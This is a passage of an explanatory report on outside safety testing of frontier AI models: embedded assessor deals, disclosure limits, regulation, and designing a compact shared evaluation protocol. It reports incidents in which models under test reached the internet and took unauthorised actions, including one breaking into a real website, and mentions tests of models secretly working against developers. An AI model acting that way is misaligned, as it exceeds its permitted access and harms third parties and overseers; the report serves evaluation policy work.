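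OpenAI's terms are better documented. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations:

| Assessor | What it examines | Scope of access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models and selected tests |
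| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | That one training run |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", without a definition |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a four-month pilot with a team of six. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December for its assessment. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow this with a longer assessment in 2027.

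Apollo Research gets code, training data and intermediate versions of models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also picks the employees that the team may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

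OpenAI has some control over publication too. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally and can't publish anything about that model. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

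Apollo Research plans two public reports. It can't publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the terms at length, thezvi welcomes the four projects but concludes that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. None of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

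Transluce also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees.

Employees on OpenAI's approved list may still be wary of speaking freely to the assessors. In October CNBC reported that OpenAI had fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders.

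By early December Apollo Research was complaining in public that it had seen less than it expected. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, who said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". The article doesn't make clear whether OpenAI narrowed the project after signing or the two sides had understood the terms differently.

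### When tests go wrong

Anthropic pulled back furthest from outside evaluation when it stopped all outside cybersecurity tests for several weeks. On 23 July 2026 its staff began to review records of earlier tests and found signs that Claude models had reached the internet. Anthropic says it responded by stopping all cyber evaluations the same day. A week later it disclosed three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet access to a faulty setting in an outside tester's environment.

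In August AISI reported an incident in one of its own tests. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

On 31 August Anthropic said outside tests had resumed, according to Reuters. Testers of unreleased models had therefore been shut out for up to 39 days. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused its in-house tests of such models, but only briefly. Outside tests understandably took longer to resume, because Anthropic can secure its own test environment more quickly than somebody else's. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* says the company introduced new rules for third-party testers.

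OpenAI had a similar accident. In an outside test, its models were told to attack a fictional target whose name happened to match a real website. OpenAI reports that the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake and that a model broke into the real site. People will associate the break-in with the developer's model, whoever made the mistake. Developers can therefore have a good reason to restrict outside tests besides the time they take and what they reveal.

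### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is more demanding than most of the voluntary arrangements. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that the code requires independent external assessors under certain conditions, and that there is little consensus on how far their assessments should go or what should happen to the results.

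The code's allowance of 20 business days for most evaluations is also longer than some developers have given outsiders. OpenAI's longest outside test of o3 took less than three weeks, and testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Not every outside test has to last 20 business days, but if regulators applied that allowance to outside tests, developers would have to start them earlier or release their models later.

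Illinois has taken a different approach with a law known as SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with it. They must also publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes both requirements. The quoted wording sets no minimum number of tests, weeks or testers, so a company that promised little in its framework could perhaps pass the audit.

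Many developers commit to little in their existing frameworks, which provide for outside evaluation "where appropriate". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one framework 25% for outside review of its test methods, partly because the developer seeks outside advice only when it sees fit.

Developers have also tried to shape the duties before they became law. SC Magazine reports that in 2024 Anthropic pressed for amendments to a Californian AI safety bill, meant to ease fears of "undue burdens" on developers. In a submission to the US government a year earlier, Anthropic (2023) supported outside auditors, provided that they were technically competent, careful about security and able to protect valuable intellectual property.

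### Volume, delay, disclosure or control

The record contains few signs that developers object mainly to the amount of testing. OpenAI listed five outside testers for o3, later accepted four embedded assessors at about the same time, and pays for Transluce's computing. If the amount is the main objection, testers could share their results. *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* described a similar arrangement, in which a developer could take one set of tests and pass the results to several countries' institutes.

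Staff time has grown even more. The Hugging Face investigation had three people on site for six days, or at most 18 person-days. Six people working full-time for four months is roughly 520 person-days, nearly 30 times as many. Developers limit how fast testers can use a model, and OpenAI says that this sometimes depends on what is technically feasible. Five testers are far fewer than the 20 or more MIPs that sent requests to climate centres, so it is unknown whether developers would accept many more.

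Delay to a release seems to matter more. OpenAI accepted four months of work by Apollo Research, but no release appears to depend on the outcome. When a release was close, outside testers had less than three weeks, and GPT-5.5 came out before AISI could check the final safeguards. The difference may also reflect the Hugging Face attack, which came before the four-month project and left OpenAI with much more to prove.

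AI developers hesitate to show outside testers their secrets and to let them publish what they have seen. OpenAI appears more relaxed about access than it used to be, since it now lets assessors see training data and unreleased models, but it is still strict about publication. For o3, it had the final say over what appeared in its own report on the model, and findings from before release needed its approval. Transluce can't publish anything about internal models. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes seven principles, one of which is that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, where early publication would help attackers, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a company ignored its own rules.

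Control over an assessment is hard to separate from limits on disclosure, because a company that chooses which employees an assessor meets is also protecting its secrets. Security could explain why OpenAI vets Transluce's staff, but it doesn't so easily explain why METR is allowed to study only one training run, or why OpenAI has to confirm what an employee said before Apollo Research can publish it. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a smaller one. METR sets its own priorities within that training run, so OpenAI has given up control over how the assessors work, though it still chooses their subject.

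Confidentiality rules could therefore solve only part of the problem. If developers also want to choose the questions, someone else would have to set the scope before the evaluation begins, as CMIP does with its core experiments.

Transluce may soon provide better evidence. It can ask for more access during its six weeks, and it has said it will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. If other assessors did the same, readers could see what developers refuse as well as what they accept.

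## How a shared AI evaluation protocol could stay small

Suppose six frontier developers agreed to run the same evaluations on every new model and publish the results in a common format, as climate centres do for CMIP. Governments, testers and customers would want to add tests, and the list could grow as CMIP6's did. Six design rules might prevent this. Some already exist in AI evaluation or in European rules, while others are inferences from CMIP's experience rather than published proposals.

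| Rule | CMIP's experience | Source of the idea for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a budget for the core, and remove an old test when adding a new one | Nobody limited the total in CMIP6 | Inference |
| Mark optional tests clearly and divide them among developers | Centres saw a voluntary list as one big demand | Inference, adapted from one centre's proposal for CMIP7 |
| Freeze each version | Late changes made centres repeat work | Published research, with inferred details |
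| Let several requesters accept one result | Common definitions removed many duplicate requests | Partly in the EU's code of practice |
| Automate the runs | Standard diagnostics run on output in a common format | Existing practice |
| Drop tests that nobody needs | Download counts were a poor guide | Published research, with an inferred rule for safety tests |

### A budget in days and staff hours

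CMIP6's organisers judged each MIP on its merits but set no limit on the total. CMIP7's panel turned down several additions to the core, which still grew slightly.

A limit on the core alone would be easy to bypass. CMIP plans a series of small "fast track" sets, starting with the Assessment Fast Track. Each set could be small while the total kept growing, so the limit needs to cover everything that participants feel obliged to run.

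Delays, staff time and access to unreleased models burden a frontier developer more than computing does, so the number of tests would be a poor way to budget AI evaluation. The core could instead be limited to, say, 20 business days and a fixed number of staff hours and outside testers. Anyone who proposed a three-day test would have to name three days of existing tests to remove.

AI benchmarks go out of date faster than CMIP's core experiments, so there should usually be an old test to remove when the organisers add a new one. They could run both tests for one round so that readers can relate the two sets of scores. They would need to keep some of the budget free for this.

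### Dividing the optional tests

One centre's proposal for CMIP7, a target number of models for each optional experiment, would also work for AI tests. Suppose that:

- *c* is the number of core tests, which every developer runs;
- *e* is the number of optional tests;
- *M* is the number of developers, each with one model;
- *m* is the number of models that run each optional test.

The optional tests then require *e* × *m* runs in total. If the developers share these equally, each one's load is:

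load = *c* + *e* × *m* ÷ *M*

If six models all run 10 core tests, and two of the six run each of 90 optional tests, each model runs an average of 10 + 90 × 2 ÷ 6 = 40 tests. If every model ran every test, each would run 100.

The drawback is that any two models can be compared directly on fewer tests. If the organisers spread the optional tests evenly, any two models have *c* + *e* × *m*(*m* − 1) ÷ (*M*(*M* − 1)) tests in common. In the example, that is 10 + 90 × 2 ÷ 30 = 16.

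| Models per optional test | Tests per developer | Tests that any two models share | Optional tests each model misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 10 | 75 |
| 2 | 40 | 16 | 60 |
| 3 | 55 | 28 | 45 |
| 4 | 70 | 46 | 30 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The missed tests matter more in AI than they would in CMIP. Climate researchers use many models to study one climate, so they can often learn enough from ten models without an eleventh. A safety test examines the model itself, so finding that one developer's model can't help someone build a weapon is little evidence that another developer's model can't.

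Division therefore suits tests that track general progress, while tests for severe dangers belong in the core. Moving nine of the 90 optional tests into the core would raise the load only from 40 tests to 19 + 81 × 2 ÷ 6 = 46.

Some tests would also have to stay together, as some CMIP experiments do. For instance, one test may measure whether a model can plan a cyberattack with its safeguards off, and another whether the safeguards block such requests. The two results are far more useful if they come from the same model.

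### Filling the gaps by prediction

Researchers can estimate some of the missing scores. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, 23% of the possible combinations. They found that two numbers per model largely determined its scores. Their method starts from the general level of each model and each benchmark, then adds an adjustment based on two factors whose weights vary by benchmark.

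When some of the known scores were hidden and predicted from the rest, half of the predictions were within 4.6 points of the true score. The method put two models in the right order 92% of the time when they were at least five points apart on a benchmark. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) presents a method that works from individual answers, even when the models answered different questions.

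A divided protocol would give such methods fewer scores to learn from. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos' data, every benchmark had scores from at least eight models, and predictions were better for benchmarks with more scores. If each optional test is run on two of six models, it gains two scores per round and takes four rounds to reach eight. By then, the oldest scores would come from outdated models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that predictions for new models were worse when the method learned only from old models.

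They also warn that a benchmark may still be needed even if its scores are predictable, because running it can show where a model fails or whether it has seen the questions before. A predicted score may be enough to compare models in general, but it can't replace a safety test, which is meant to find what nobody expected.

### Developers who skip embarrassing tests

If developers can choose their optional tests, they may leave out the ones their model does badly on. A developer could run all 90 tests privately and publish only the 30 best results. Climate centres have less reason to do this, since they seldom lose customers over a poor simulation.

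The organisers could choose each developer's optional tests at random once the model is final. In the example, a model would have a one in three chance of getting any particular test. If the organisers made a new draw for every release, a developer would have about a 70% chance, or 1 − (2/3)³, of facing that test at least once in three releases.

Under a voluntary protocol, the organisers couldn't force a developer to run the tests it drew, just as CMIP can't assign experiments to centres. But they could publish a list of the tests each developer had declined, as Transluce has promised to report what OpenAI refuses it. Without this list, readers couldn't tell whether a developer had refused a missing test or had never drawn it. Some refusals would have good reasons, such as security, which the developer could state.

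### How many questions a test needs

A fixed budget also goes further if the tests are shorter. Suppose a model answers a share *p* of all possible questions of some kind correctly, and a tester asks it *n* of them at random. The standard error, which is the typical gap between the measured score and the true share, is:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If a model's true share of correct answers is 50%, the standard error of its measured score is 5 percentage points with 100 questions and 1.6 points with 1,000. The true share is usually within two standard errors of the measured score, so the margin is about 10 points either way with 100 questions and about 3 with 1,000. A test of 100 questions is therefore large enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but too small to detect an improvement of three points.

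Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, can get more information from each question. It gives every model an ability θ and every question a difficulty *b*. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) states the simplest version, in which the chance of a correct answer is:

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−*a*(θ − *b*)</sup>)

Here *a* controls how sharply the chance rises with ability. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and 95% when *a* is 1 and ability exceeds difficulty by 3.

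The information a question provides about a model's ability is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the model's probability of answering correctly. This product is 0.25 for a well-matched question, where *P* is 0.5, and 0.045 for a very easy one, where *P* is about 0.953. One well-matched question therefore provides as much information as between five and six very easy ones. Researchers estimate the questions' difficulties from earlier models' answers and can then pick the most useful questions.

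*tinyBenchmarks* (2024) used this approach to select 100 questions from much larger benchmarks. *Scales++* (2025) reports that these small sets estimated the full scores with an average error of about 2%. It also says the main drawback of such methods is that they need results from many earlier models. *tinyBenchmarks* used results from several hundred. *MINCE* (2026) describes a method that needs only seven, a more realistic number for a protocol among six developers.

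### Fixed or adaptive tests

An adaptive test gives a model harder questions after correct answers and easier ones after mistakes, and stops when the estimate of the model's ability is precise enough. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) reports that adaptive tests on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, needed 53% fewer questions on average than random selection to reach the same reliability, and up to 86% fewer.

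In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, She and Lin (2026) compared several methods for estimating a full benchmark score from fewer questions. They used an agent that answers questions about data at Meta. Its full benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours. They calibrated the methods on the earlier half of 574 past runs and tested them on the later half. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

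| Method | 100 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 2.94 | 1.79 |
| Fixed set, spread evenly over difficulty | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| Adaptive, with one ability per run | 2.92 | 1.37 |
| Adaptive, with several abilities per run | 1.97 | 1.03 |

The most elaborate adaptive test was the most accurate, but She and Lin deployed the fixed set because it was simpler to operate. The fixed set also worked for five other families of agents without recalibration.

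A shared protocol would probably work best with fixed question sets too. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) notes that adaptive tests take longer because the questions come one at a time, and that models are harder to compare when they answer different questions. Adaptive tests also reduce the error only from 1.40 to 1.03 points, which makes little practical difference because even the full 519 questions have a standard error of 2.2 points for an agent that passes half of them.

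Choosing questions carefully doesn't always work better than choosing them at random. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) tried two ways of choosing questions by item response theory, and neither was reliably better than random selection at recovering the ranking of models. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) finds that random sets often work well but are unstable, since one unlucky draw can give misleading results.

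### Why short tests fail on stronger models

Frontier developers mostly need to test models that are better than any before them, and the cleverest short tests are least accurate for such models. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) used results from a public leaderboard of open models. With 30 earlier models as a guide, the study chose a tenth of the questions in each of seven benchmarks and predicted the full scores of other models.

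They did this once with a representative mix of models. Then they took the 30 earlier models only from the weaker half of the leaderboard and predicted the scores of the top 30%. These are the average errors in points:

| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Bowyer and colleagues' selection and prediction | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| tinyBenchmarks' method | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Random questions, simple average | 2.8 | 3.1 |
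| Random questions with a statistical correction | 2.4 | 2.9 |

The method of selecting questions that worked best for models similar to earlier ones worked worst for stronger models. It favours questions that were of medium difficulty for the earlier models. A much stronger model may get nearly all of them right, so the results can't show how much stronger it is. Bowyer and colleagues found that the method tends to underestimate models near the top, which is more dangerous in a safety test than overestimating them. Random selection still worked because it doesn't depend on how earlier models behaved.

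The comparison is deliberately harsh, since a new model is rarely so far ahead of every model used to build the test. But even when Bowyer and colleagues drew the earlier models from the bottom 70%, their method was off by an average of 7.6 points.

Models from a new developer were much less of a problem than stronger models. When Bowyer and colleagues left out a whole family of models, such as all of Google's, the average error stayed at about 1.5 points. A set of questions chosen using some developers' models could therefore work for other developers' models of similar ability.

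For a release decision, the organisers should use a large random sample of questions, or a sample spread evenly across difficulty levels with harder questions added. Developers could still use heavily shortened tests to track a model during training, when an error of a few points matters less and they may run the same test hundreds of times.

### Long tasks are harder to cut

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* proposes keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. On seven benchmarks, this removed 44–70% of the tasks and largely preserved the ranking of agents, but it was less successful at predicting their actual scores. With the best selection methods, predictions explained 90% of the variation in scores when they were based on the benchmark's other agents, but only 65% when the agent used an unfamiliar scaffold.

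That is good enough for a leaderboard, but a safety threshold depends on what a model can do rather than how it ranks. The study recommends running the full benchmark after a big jump in ability or when someone needs an absolute score, and both situations are common in frontier safety testing.

The savings are also small for a large company. Shortening the six benchmarks that have cost data would save a median of about $450 per agent. This could help a university, but a frontier developer would gain more from a shorter test period or less work for its staff.

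Shortening a benchmark would save more when its tasks take an agent days, but benchmarks of such tasks are already small. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) has 77 tasks. If a model solves half of them, the standard error of its score is 5.7 percentage points, and with half as many tasks it would be about 8. METR's set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the standard error at the same success rate would be 9 points.

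*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* is instead designed to get more information from each run by scoring an agent's progress during a task as well as the final result. A run that fails near the end therefore scores higher than one that never got started. Ten checkpoints within a task give less information than ten separate tasks, because an agent that gets stuck early can't reach the later checkpoints. But the extra scores require no additional runs.

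### Rare dangers need many attempts

A small core may miss behaviour that is rare but serious. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>:

| Attempts | Chance of seeing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Item response theory assumes that a model's ability explains its answers, so it is little help with rare failures, which may have nothing to do with ability.

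A core with few different tests can still include thousands of questions. At the $0.39 per attempt calculated earlier for short questions, 3,000 attempts cost $1,170. Staff set up the test once, and it then runs automatically. With long tasks at $300 each, the same number of attempts would cost $900,000, so organisers could afford this only for a few of the most serious dangers.

A fixed list of tests also cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of, so a developer would still need open-ended testing by experts and monitoring of how people and agents use the model.

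### Freeze the rules but change the questions

An AI protocol could avoid many of the late changes that troubled CMIP7's centres by freezing each version for a fixed period, perhaps a year. Each version would specify the types of task, the scaffold, the computing limits and the scoring. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* similarly recommends leaving the set of tasks unchanged until occasional full runs show that it no longer ranks agents well.

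Test designers will still find mistakes in their tests. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* corrected its first version and now separates the scoring software from the agent, so an agent can't interfere with its own score. If a correction affects only the scoring, the organisers can rescore stored runs, just as a climate centre can convert its raw output again. If it changes the task, the correction should wait for the next version unless the mistake could alter a decision about releasing a model.

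Developers may train their models for a small fixed core of tests, deliberately or not. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that benchmark results influence what developers improve, and Stevens suspected that climate modellers had tuned their models to the standard tests. Freezing the questions as well as the rules would make this worse, because the questions may leak into training data.

The organisers could instead draw new questions from a private pool for every model. If one model gets slightly harder questions, they can use item response theory to correct its score, provided they have measured the difficulty of each question. They could also have a language model write new questions. Researchers testing adaptive selection on AIR-Bench generated two more sets of 1,000 questions this way. Long tasks would be too expensive to replace so often.

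The optional tests can also help detect whether a developer trained a model for the core. If the model scores much higher on the core than its optional results would predict, the developer may have done so. An unusual set of strengths could produce the same gap, so it would be a reason to investigate rather than proof.

### One result for several requesters

AI testers would have to agree on common methods, as the MIPs agreed on common definitions, before a developer could give them all the same result. Anyone who wanted a separate test could first explain what the shared one leaves out.

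This would reduce the number of independent checks, and a mistake in a shared test would mislead everyone who relied on it. The organisers could keep some of the budget for repeating tests that give surprising or borderline results.

The EU's code of practice gives developers another way to rely on an earlier result. According to the online article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can skip independent external evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code. The only other exemption is for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that similarly safe models may also be exempt from publishing summaries of their safety documents.

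*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models at the same time. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it may be able to use this clause. Three related models might then need one full external evaluation instead of three.

The clause reduces repeated work across related models, but it doesn't reduce the number of requesters who want to test the same model. How well it works also depends on how developers show that two models are similar. Comparable benchmark scores are part of the test, but two models with much the same general ability can still differ in rare behaviour or in how easily someone can get round their safeguards. A short check of each model's safeguards would cover some of that risk.

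### Automated runs and the choice of what to drop

Much AI testing is already automatic, like the diagnostics in CMIP7's Rapid Evaluation Framework. Meta's data agent goes through tens of thousands of evaluation runs, too many for people to start and mark individually. The organisers of a shared protocol could give developers a software package to run on their own computers, so that fewer outsiders would need access to an unreleased model. The organisers would still need to observe or repeat some runs, because a developer could alter the package or rerun it until it got a good result.

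Automation helps less where the quality of a test depends on human skill, as in METR's elicitation and AISI's search for jailbreaks. This work needs its own share of the staff hours, or the core will gradually fill with the tests that are easiest to automate.

When the budget is full, the organisers must decide what to drop. Download counts were a poor guide for CMIP, and AI benchmarks have no better measure of use. Zeng and Papailiopoulos suggest measuring how well a test's scores can be predicted from other tests. Using five benchmarks, they predicted the rest of a model's public scores with a median error of 3.9 points. That figure somewhat understates the error, because they included the five benchmarks themselves and counted their error as zero. They also chose the five using the same data, and they advise repeating the selection as models change.

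Predictable results are a good reason to drop one of several similar mathematics tests, but not to drop a test for dangerous abilities. If every model so far has failed to design a working biological weapon, the next result is easy to predict, but the test is still needed to detect the first model that succeeds.

For safety tests, the organisers could instead ask anyone who requests a test which result would make them act, for example by delaying a release or requiring stronger safeguards. CMIP7 required a similar justification for data requests. If no plausible result would change anyone's decision, developers shouldn't have to run the test.
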